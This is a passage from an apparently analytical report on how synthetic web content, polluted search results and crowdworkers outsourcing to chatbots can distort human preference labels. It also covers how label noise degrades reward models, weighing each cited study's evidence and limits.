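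On this test, the raters in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their total errors rose in all three set-ups, and with the task-specific reward they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If they had only become more generous, they would have approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and much of the effect on their total errors would have cancelled out.

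*EduPanel* (2026) shows a similar weakness in experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the judge's correct outputs, so they let 56% of the bad outputs and 90% of the good ones pass, which is close to the third rater above. The experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output.

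A chatbot can produce a persuasive explanation for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

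| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments really improved how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces raised acceptance regardless of correctness. Their figures don't support this very well. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two was as wide as with two-sided arguments. People who saw both sides were less inclined to accept answers overall, and accepted the fewest wrong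 ones. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could also be chance.

Participants were more likely to accept an answer, but less likely to judge it correctly, when they found its reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

### Doubting what is true

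People who know that the web is full of fakes may also doubt accurate pages. Most people in a survey by Dolezal and colleagues thought they were seeing more false information, but the team found no fall in accuracy. If that impression makes raters warier of everything they read, they will approve fewer true answers.

The illusory truth effect is the difference between how true repeated and new statements seem. Ye and colleagues found that when participants learned at first exposure that a statement was false or came from an unreliable source, repetition on average made it seem less true than a new statement (g = −0.18). General warnings that some of the statements might be false did not significantly change the effect. But a warning that made people doubt repeated and new statements equally would leave the difference unchanged, so these studies could easily miss a general rise in suspicion.

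Signs of uncertainty can also lower people's confidence in their own conclusions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. On a five-point scale, people's confidence in their final answers fell from 4.25 to 4.09 with one display and to 3.96 with another, while a display that marked individual tokens had no significant effect. With every display, people were still more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong. However, lower confidence might make some raters less willing to commit to a judgment.

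Learning to recognise synthetic media would help raters only in some situations. On the rating screen, both answers are normally machine-made, so their origin gives no reason to prefer either. When a rater looks something up, a page's origin could be a useful clue, provided that machine-made pages are less accurate than others. If they are about as accurate, a rater who avoids whatever looks machine-made will reject true and false claims alike. Spotting synthetic media and spotting errors are separate skills, and a high score on one is weak evidence of the other.

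None of the experiments above varied how much synthetic media people had seen before judging answers. To test the effect of this exposure, researchers could randomly assign raters to read mostly machine-made or mostly human-written parenting posts for several weeks, with the same share of false claims in each set. A third group could read machine-made posts with more false claims. All three groups would then judge the same true and false answers about honey, coughs and milk. If raters approved fewer of both the true and the false answers, the exposure would have made them more suspicious. If they approved more of the false answers and just as many of the true ones, it would have damaged their judgement.

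## What happens when raters check facts on a polluted web

A rater who doesn't know whether a six-month-old can have honey could look it up, given permission and time to search. Whether the search improves the label depends on what it returns.

### What raters may look up

Instructions to raters about checking facts vary widely. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset of human preferences, let raters use a public search engine to check answers against sources that aren't behind a paywall. They forbid copying text from ChatGPT or similar systems, but a rater could obey that rule and still rely on AI-generated pages. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers asked crowdworkers to compare answers about 266 misconceptions and told them not to check facts with outside sources. This protected the workers from polluted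 search results but left them to rely on their own beliefs, which could be wrong.

Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported on Google's guidelines for people who rated answers from Bard, its chatbot at the time. Raters were told to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. Deadlines could be as short as three minutes, and one example in the instructions concerned the right dose of a blood-pressure drug. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* gives a range of 60 seconds to several minutes per task, which some raters called too short to research technical topics. Google told Alba that some contractors may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that ratings don't directly affect its models'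 output. These accounts come from Bard's early days, and time limits may be longer now.

Raters may not put accuracy first even when they can search. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A rater who found the warm, detailed answer about honey more helpful might see no reason to look anything up.

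### Searching can increase belief in false news

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments with Americans between 2019 and 2021 to test how searching online affects people's judgement of news articles. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and usually sent them to participants within three days of publication. Participants judged whether each article's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

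In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched before judging and another judged without being told to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
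| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, using Google | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

The first result means that about 36% of participants believed a false article after searching, compared with about 30% of those who were not told to search. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to false.

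The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are topics or search terms for which a search engine finds little reliable information. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another and use distinctive phrases that reliable sites avoid, so searching for one of those phrases returns several pages that seem to confirm the story. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the top ten Google results, and the team looked up each news site's score from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate sites for reliability. Among participants who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

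Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people's search terms partly determine what they see. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. For a false article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

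A rater could make the same mistake by searching for a phrase copied from an answer. A search for "can babies have honey" will probably find advice from health authorities. But if the wrong answer uses an invented name for its honey remedy, a search for that name may find only pages that recommend the remedy.

### How much this tells us about raters

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose slightly more than belief in false ones, so people became more willing to believe news in general and no worse at telling true from false. In the before-and-after experiments, belief in false articles rose by two to five points more than belief in true ones, which suggests worse judgement. But many people had already rated the true articles correctly, which left less room for belief in them to rise.

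Raters are probably more like the separate groups, since they would normally search before choosing. If a rater looks up both answers and comes to believe both a little more, the comparison may not change much. Looking up only one answer is a bigger problem, because the search could lead the rater to favour that answer whether or not it is right.

The experiments have other weaknesses. In the fifth, which produced the largest effect, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group. The people who finished in each group were similar in age, education and other recorded traits, but could still have differed in how they judged news. Fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but lost statistical significance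 in two of the four experiments they rechecked. The effect was weakest for articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false, so it may be weak for questions such as the one about honey, where doctors agree.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the queries from the fifth experiment and argue that how people search matters more than whether they search. People who correctly rejected a false article made more searches on average (1.82, compared with 1.53), used fewer words from the headline and saw sites with better NewsGuard scores. But the reanalysis included only people who searched, so it can't show that searching is harmless. It's also possible that people who were already suspicious searched more.

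The team then ran its own experiment, in which 200 people each checked one misleading article and some received a tip about searching. Of those advised to read all the search results before writing a query, 78% identified the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those given no tip. This is promising, but the groups averaged only 40 people, and the tips made no significant difference to the quality of the search results, the measure the team had chosen in advance. Participants took an average of seven minutes to check a single article and complete a questionnaire, more than twice the shortest deadline Alba reported.

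### What synthetic pages do to search results

Aslett and colleagues finished collecting data a year before ChatGPT's release, so people probably wrote most of the unreliable pages in their experiments. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what might happen as models write more of them. The researchers, who work for the search company Naver, use the term "retrieval collapse" for a two-stage decline in search results. Machine-made pages first crowd out other sources, and then low-quality or deliberately false pages get in.

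They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with answers that people have validated, and used Google to find ten web pages for each. They then made two sets of synthetic pages:

- **Polished pages.** A small language model combined random selections of the Google results into new articles and added keywords to help them rank. This imitated a content farm, a business that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic.
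- **False pages.** A model wrote an engaging article without seeing the Google results, and another step replaced names, numbers and other facts with plausible but wrong ones.

A stronger model compared every page with the reference answer. It judged 52% of the original pages correct, 67% of the polished ones, and 38% of those meant to be false. The content farm's polished pages were therefore more accurate than the web pages they copied.

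The researchers added synthetic pages one at a time until there were 20 for every 10 originals, or 67% of the total. At each stage, a ranking system chose the 10 best pages and a language model answered the question from them. One ranking system was BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and the other was a language model.

| Pages added | Ranking system | Synthetic share of top ten | Answer accuracy, start to end |
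|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | BM25 | 81% | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Polished | Language model | 80% | 68.4% to 70.2% |
| False | BM25 | 19% | 68.2% to 65.6% |
| False | Language model | 0.1% | 68.4% to 67.9% |

Both systems favoured the polished pages, which made up a larger share of the top ten results than of the whole collection. Accuracy hardly changed, which is unsurprising because these pages were right more often than the originals. But the searcher loses independent evidence, because several of the top ten pages may be rewrites of the same few sources.

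BM25 returned some false pages, but far fewer than their 67% share of the collection would suggest. The researchers have only thin evidence for their claim that this pollution harms the final answers. With the language-model ranker, accuracy varied by 2.4 points, from 66.6% to 69.0%, even though almost no false pages reached the top ten. The fall under BM25 was barely larger, at 2.6 points. The answering model cited false pages only 0.5% of the time, and it may have been able to answer some questions without the retrieved pages.

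The experiment also doesn't show that the first stage of the decline leads to the second, because the researchers tested the polished pages and the false pages separately. It didn't involve people, either. A rater who reads the search results directly has no model to filter out the bad ones, and with BM25 about two of the ten results would come from the false set.

### Machine-made sources in AI search answers

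A rater in a hurry may read only an AI search engine's summary. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the sources each cited. They extracted text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share ranged from about 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot.

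The true figure may be higher. In the researchers' test, Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, and never wrongly flagged human writing, the true figure would be about 23%. Some of the flagged pages were research papers on PubMed Central, a US government archive, and a model may only have polished their language.

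A rater would have had trouble spotting these sources, since none of the 200 flagged pages the researchers checked had a statement about AI use. The researchers did not check whether the pages were accurate, so the 16% measures how often AI search engines rely on machine-made text, not how often that text makes their answers wrong.

### Circular confirmation

Checking several pages helps because they are unlikely to share a mistake by accident. Suppose 30% of pages give the same wrong answer. If a rater opens three pages that people wrote independently, all three will be wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three are rewrites of one page, they will all be wrong 30% of the time, and the rater will feel just as sure.

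Circular confirmation is the case in which the shared mistake came from a model in the first place. For honey, it would go like this:

1. **A model makes the mistake.** A chatbot says that honey in warm water is a safe cough remedy for a six-month-old. Researchers have measured mistakes of this kind many times. The answering model in Yu and colleagues' experiment got almost a third of its questions wrong even before they added any synthetic pages.
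2. **Web pages repeat it.** Someone publishes the advice on a parenting site, and other sites use models to rewrite it. Several teams have measured how much of the web is machine-made, but those figures don't show how many pages share one model's mistake. This step is inferred.
3. **A search finds those pages.** Machine-made pages do appear in ordinary search results and in the sources of AI search engines, and researchers have measured both. That pages with the same mistake appear together is an inference.
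4. **The rater takes their agreement as proof.** Aslett and colleagues measured something similar, but with news readers and mostly human-written pages, and their link between bad results and false belief is a correlation.
5. **The rater approves the mistake.** The rater chooses the answer that recommends honey, and the preference label goes into the training data. None of these experiments measured this step with working raters.

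Allaham and Diakopoulos found an example of part of this chain. One of the sites with the most AI-generated sources was factually.co, which had 28 flagged pages. Its operators describe it on the homepage as an "AI-powered research tool" and admit that it isn't perfect. AI search engines were therefore citing another AI system's research as evidence. The researchers did not report whether any of those pages were wrong or whether a rater ever relied on them.

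### Where the chain can break

One reliable page may be enough to stop a rater from approving the mistake, and the best-known sites seem to have less machine-made text. Visokay and colleagues found this across the web, and the citations of AI search engines show a similar pattern. The 25 sites these engines cited most, which included Wikipedia and several government sites, received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. The gap is large, although the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first counts repeated citations of the same page and the second counts each page once.

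Searching can also make people more sceptical of false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 before the search to 1.9 after. The study was small and the initial ratings were already low, so it is weak evidence about people who find a false claim convincing.

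Training raters may help more than just telling them to search. Professional fact-checkers practise lateral reading, which means leaving a page to look up the page and its author in independent sources. *Lateral reading* (2021) cites several studies in which school and college students became better at evaluating online content after learning fact-checkers' methods. Raters could learn these methods too, but they would need enough time to use them.

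A rater making one quick search may also now be less likely to see reliable fact-checks, even though they remain online. Poynter (2025) reported that Google was retiring ClaimReview, the system it used to highlight fact-checks from established news organisations in search results.

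## When raters pass their work to a language model

A rater who is short of time may paste two answers about honey into a chatbot instead of searching for the facts. The effect depends on which part of the job the chatbot does. If it writes an example answer, the new model learns to imitate an older model. If it writes only the reason for the rater's choice, the reward model is unaffected because standard training ignores the reason. If it makes the choice, the preference data includes a machine's judgement labelled as a person's.

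Most of the evidence concerns writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort and leaves the most traces. A click leaves almost none.

### How often people outsource writing

The first estimate came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for the same task years earlier. It attributed between 33% and 46% of the new summaries to a model, depending on the confidence threshold. It correctly identified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human, so it probably produced few false positives. But the sample had only 46 summaries, and the confidence intervals for the two figures span 20% to 61%.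 Chatbots are also good at summarising, so the result is weak evidence of how often workers outsource other tasks.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that models had produced 33% to 35% of the summaries.

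In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked participants directly, and 34% said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. That figure counts everyone who had ever used one, so the share of answers written with a model could be much smaller. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, about a quarter of the roughly 800 Prolific users in the survey did it sometimes and fewer than 10% did it very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, so some of these answers may still contain the person's own opinion. But people don't always admit to using a chatbot. In the Prolific summary experiments, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strictest checks admitted it.

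More recent figures for Prolific are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from 928 participants in mid-2025, of whom about 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted outside text, or admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, in groups of about 50 who took the same survey about drones.

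This doesn't necessarily mean Prolific users have become more honest since 2023. A short opinion is easier to write than a medical summary, and a check for pasting misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. The gap between the platforms is more convincing because both groups took the same survey and went through the same checks. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

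### Surveys completed without a person

A language model can also do the whole task. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that filled in surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, simple questions that researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. Such an agent could probably choose between two chatbot answers too.

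The experiment shows that such fraud is possible, but not that it is common, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of its scale. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues mainly object that passing checks in one survey is much easier than keeping a believable account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

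Studies disagree on how common these agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a test of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform, and the flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot check, according to Westwood in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of these failures may not be autonomous agents, because a person who pasted the test question into a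 chatbot might also fail.

### What researchers have noticed in their own data

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 44 had seen signs of language model use. The 44% is a share of researchers rather than of workers or answers, so a researcher who found one suspicious reply among thousands counts the same as one who found hundreds.

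The figure could be too high, because researchers with a bad experience may have been keener to take part, or too low, because others may have missed language model use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had probably run more studies and may also have been better at spotting such use.

The survey shows how machine-made answers can end up in a dataset that its makers describe as human. Of the 44 researchers, 25 excluded at least some of the suspicious answers, but six kept some without treating them differently. Of the 100 surveyed, 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models, both purposes close to rating.

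### Evidence about preference clicks

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often working raters let a chatbot choose their preference labels. The nearest evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions in Xu and Malkin's survey. One tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. They suggest that some people used a chatbot for the writing and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much thought.

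If raters do the same, the figures for free text overstate how many preference labels come from a model, although the labels would still be bad. But the comparison is weak, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, while most of the other participants were on Prolific. The platforms' different workforces could explain much of the gap. Rating can also take far more effort than answering a survey question. A rater comparing two long research reports could save a lot of reading by asking a chatbot.

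Reporting on AI contractors shows that some do break the rules. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that they had used it on evaluation tasks, and that internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. Futurism describes internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained from the data-labelling company Scale AI. The documents contain complaints of "spam", including gibberish and GPT-generated text, from contributors to a programme for training Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. These dismissals and complaints cover only the cases that someone caught, so they can't be used to calculate how often contractors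 break the rules.

Some projects allow raters to use language models, which others punish. The rater guidelines in *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)*, which describes a large preference dataset, covered the use of language models and web search. A "human" preference label may therefore be partly based on a model's output even when the rater has followed every instruction.

### Why copied labels defeat a majority vote

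Companies and researchers often ask several people to judge the same item. *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* describes a common rule that counts a label as correct if at least three of five raters chose it independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, because three people rarely make the same mistake.

Now suppose two of the five copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time. When the model is right, the majority is almost certain to be right, since only one of the other three has to agree. When the model is wrong, all three of the others have to be right, which happens 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Overall, the majority is right in

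0.8 × 0.992 + 0.2 × 0.512 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. If three raters copy the model, they outvote the other two every time and the accuracy is simply the model's 80%. The company has then paid five people for one machine's opinion.

Careless clicking does a different kind of damage:

| Raters not doing the work | If they copy one model | If they click at random |
|---|---|---|
| None of five | 94% | 94% |
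| Two of five | 90% | 82% |
| Three of five | 80% | 73% |
| 40% of a very large crowd | 80% | Almost 100% |

In a group of five raters, random clicks are worse than copied ones. But a company can fix random errors by hiring more raters, because they cancel out as the group grows, while copied errors don't. If 40% of a large crowd copies a model that is wrong, only 48% of all votes will be right (80% of the remaining 60%), and the majority will almost always be wrong. With this much copying, adding raters lowers the group's accuracy from 90% towards 80%.

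Copying can also make the data look better. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of two-way choices, while two who copy the same output will always agree. A company that treats agreement as a sign of quality may therefore reward the copiers. A majority vote of five independent raters with 80% accuracy would be right 94% of the time, but that is an optimistic baseline because real raters' mistakes are never fully independent, especially if they have read the same web pages.

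### When a chatbot's help improves the labels

All of this assumes that the model is no better than the raters, but on some factual questions it will be better. If five independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. They would do better if they all copied a model that is right 80% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about botulism might well label the honey question better after asking a good chatbot.

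In a Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that a classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the keywords carrying the abstracts' essential information, compared with 31% for human summaries. The model-attributed summaries were also much more alike. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, half of the respondents who gave an opinion on acceptable use thought some help from a model could be acceptable in some situations, such as polishing grammar or answering factual questions.

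The argument is much weaker for matters of taste, tone or personal values, where the company wants to know what people think. Secret help is a problem even for factual questions, because a company that wants a model's judgment can get it directly for less money, choose the model and record its use. If a rater's chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model in training, the rater will approve those mistakes, and the label will still appear to be an independent check.

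### Instructions, blocked pasting and timing checks

The best test of simple safeguards is another experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, who randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summary task. Some workers were directly asked not to use language models, and others saw a hint to use their own words. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all. The table shows the estimated share of summaries that a model wrote.

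| Instruction | No obstacle | Text as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate of language model use by a little over 40%. The request and the obstacles each did little on their own, and with about 80 people in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Workers who saw the direct request also kept fewer of the important keywords in the summaries that the classifier judged human.

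Blocking copying and pasting may replace one kind of bad answer with another. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants might still have used a model, compared with 84% before. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one relied on records of pasting. 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, and 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's code. Preference labels are even harder to protect this way, because a rater can give a chatbot a screenshot of both answers and click on the one it picks, without pasting anything back.

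Timing checks are popular but don't reliably catch chatbot use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed it, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took longer than other people (a median of 607 seconds compared with 372), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that response-time patterns weren't enough to show that there were bots on Prolific, though its authors had earlier offered them as possible evidence. A minimum time can still catch people who rush.

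Some researchers prefer a small in-house team whose work they can spot-check. In-house raters are easier to train and observe, and they aren't anonymous as they would be on a crowdwork platform. But Velutharambath and colleagues' survey supports this approach with opinions, not a measured drop in chatbot use. There is stronger evidence for choosing a better platform, given the gap between Prolific and MTurk.

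### Checking raters against one another

A click has no writing style to analyse, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for cheating in the pattern of each rater's choices. Their method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the correct ones. Raters who copy the same model also agree with one another, so the method gives credit only for agreement that copying the model can't explain.

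For a choice between answers A and B, it works like this:

1. The company asks a language model to judge the same comparisons, then sorts them into two piles according to whether the model chose A or B.
2. Within one pile, it picks a comparison that both the rater and a colleague have judged. If they made the same choice, the rater gains a point.
3. It then picks a different comparison from the same pile that the colleague has judged. If the colleague's choice there matches the rater's choice on the original comparison, the rater loses a point.
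4. It repeats this many times, with different colleagues and both piles, and averages the results.

The score is therefore an estimate of

P(agree on the same comparison) − P(match on different comparisons)

within each pile, averaged over the piles. Suppose that in the pile where the model chose A, A is really the better answer in 70% of comparisons and B in 30%. Two careful raters who each spot the better answer 80% of the time will agree on the same comparison 68% of the time. Each chooses A 62% of the time, so their choices on different comparisons will match about 53% of the time. Their expected score in this pile is 0.15. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, which matches a careful colleague's choice 62% of the time whichever comparison the colleague is judging. The copier's expected score is zero, and so is a random clicker's.

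Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a real dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Nobody knew which of the raters had cheated, if any, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common rating. The researchers then measured how often a genuine rater scored higher than a cheater, where 50% would be no better than guessing. The new method averaged 85%, compared with 65% to 70% for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of trials it fell to 77% or below, while the alternatives fell to 45% or below.

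These results are promising, but the test favoured the method because the company and the cheaters both used GPT-4. When the two models differ, sorting by the company's model leaves more of the other model's choices unexplained, so copiers can earn points by agreeing with one another. The method also assumes that a rater either does the work or copies, so it may miss someone who forms an opinion and then lets a chatbot settle the close calls. Even in this test, some genuine raters scored below the average cheater, so a company that dismissed everyone with a low score would lose some honest people.

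The labels also give the method little information when careful people and the model nearly always agree. If a good chatbot and an attentive rater would both reject the honey remedy and agree on everything else, their labels would be identical, and no score based on those labels could distinguish them.

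## What wrong labels do to a reward model

A preference label may be wrong because the rater held a false belief, was misled by a fluent answer or copied a chatbot's choice. Training uses only the recorded choice, so a single wrong label does the same damage whatever caused it. The total damage from many wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or consistently favour the same kind of answer.

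### Random errors shrink the gap between scores

Suppose careful raters prefer the correct answer about honey with probability p, but a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention reverses each label with probability e. The label favours the correct answer if the rater preferred it and made no slip, or if the rater preferred the wrong answer and a slip reversed the choice. Adding these probabilities gives

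observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If raters prefer the correct answer 80% of the time and 20% of their labels are flipped at random, the labels favor the correct answer only 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reduces the gap between the two answers' scores from 1.39 to 0.75. The correct answer still scores higher at any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the labels are random, and above 50% the wrong answer scores higher.

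Randomly flipped labels shrink large score gaps the most. With a 20% flip rate, no answer can win more than 80% of comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but its scores distinguish less clearly between a slightly worse answer and a much worse one.

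More labels help, because random errors cancel out. If 25 raters judge the honey pair, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so errors have to average out across similar pairs, such as other questions about what babies can eat. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that noisy labels simply require more samples.

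### Flipping labels on purpose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed test of how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

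Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the small model and about 33% for the larger one. The formula above predicts that a small gap will halve at a flip rate of 25% and a large gap at a lower rate. The small model's result is consistent with this, but the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than it would have if the model had fit the labels exactly.

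Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The formula leads us to expect this, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss many bad labels. Wu gives the real example of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset that had a scoring bug. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

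Tuning a language model depends on the size of the scores relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every gap between scores halved, developers could make up for it by weakening the penalty. But Wu also found changes that rescaling can't fix. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model disagreed with its clean counterpart about which answer was better in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped, in 20%. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30%. Even with half the labels flipped, which left nothing to learn from them, the model still tended to score longer answers higher.

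Some wrong labels did much more damage than others. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the smallest gaps between scores or those with the largest. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. The small model disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap flips and on 23% after the large-gap flips.

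Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close calls. The result is still surprising, because a wrong label on a clear-cut pair contradicts the scores more strongly and should cause a larger correction. Someone should repeat the test on other datasets. If the result holds up, it matters for synthetic media, because a familiar claim is most likely to sway a rater when the call is close.

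Wu also tested whether worse reward models lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the clean reward model then scored the picks. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. The advantage over a random answer shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so its developer would have seen apparent progress.

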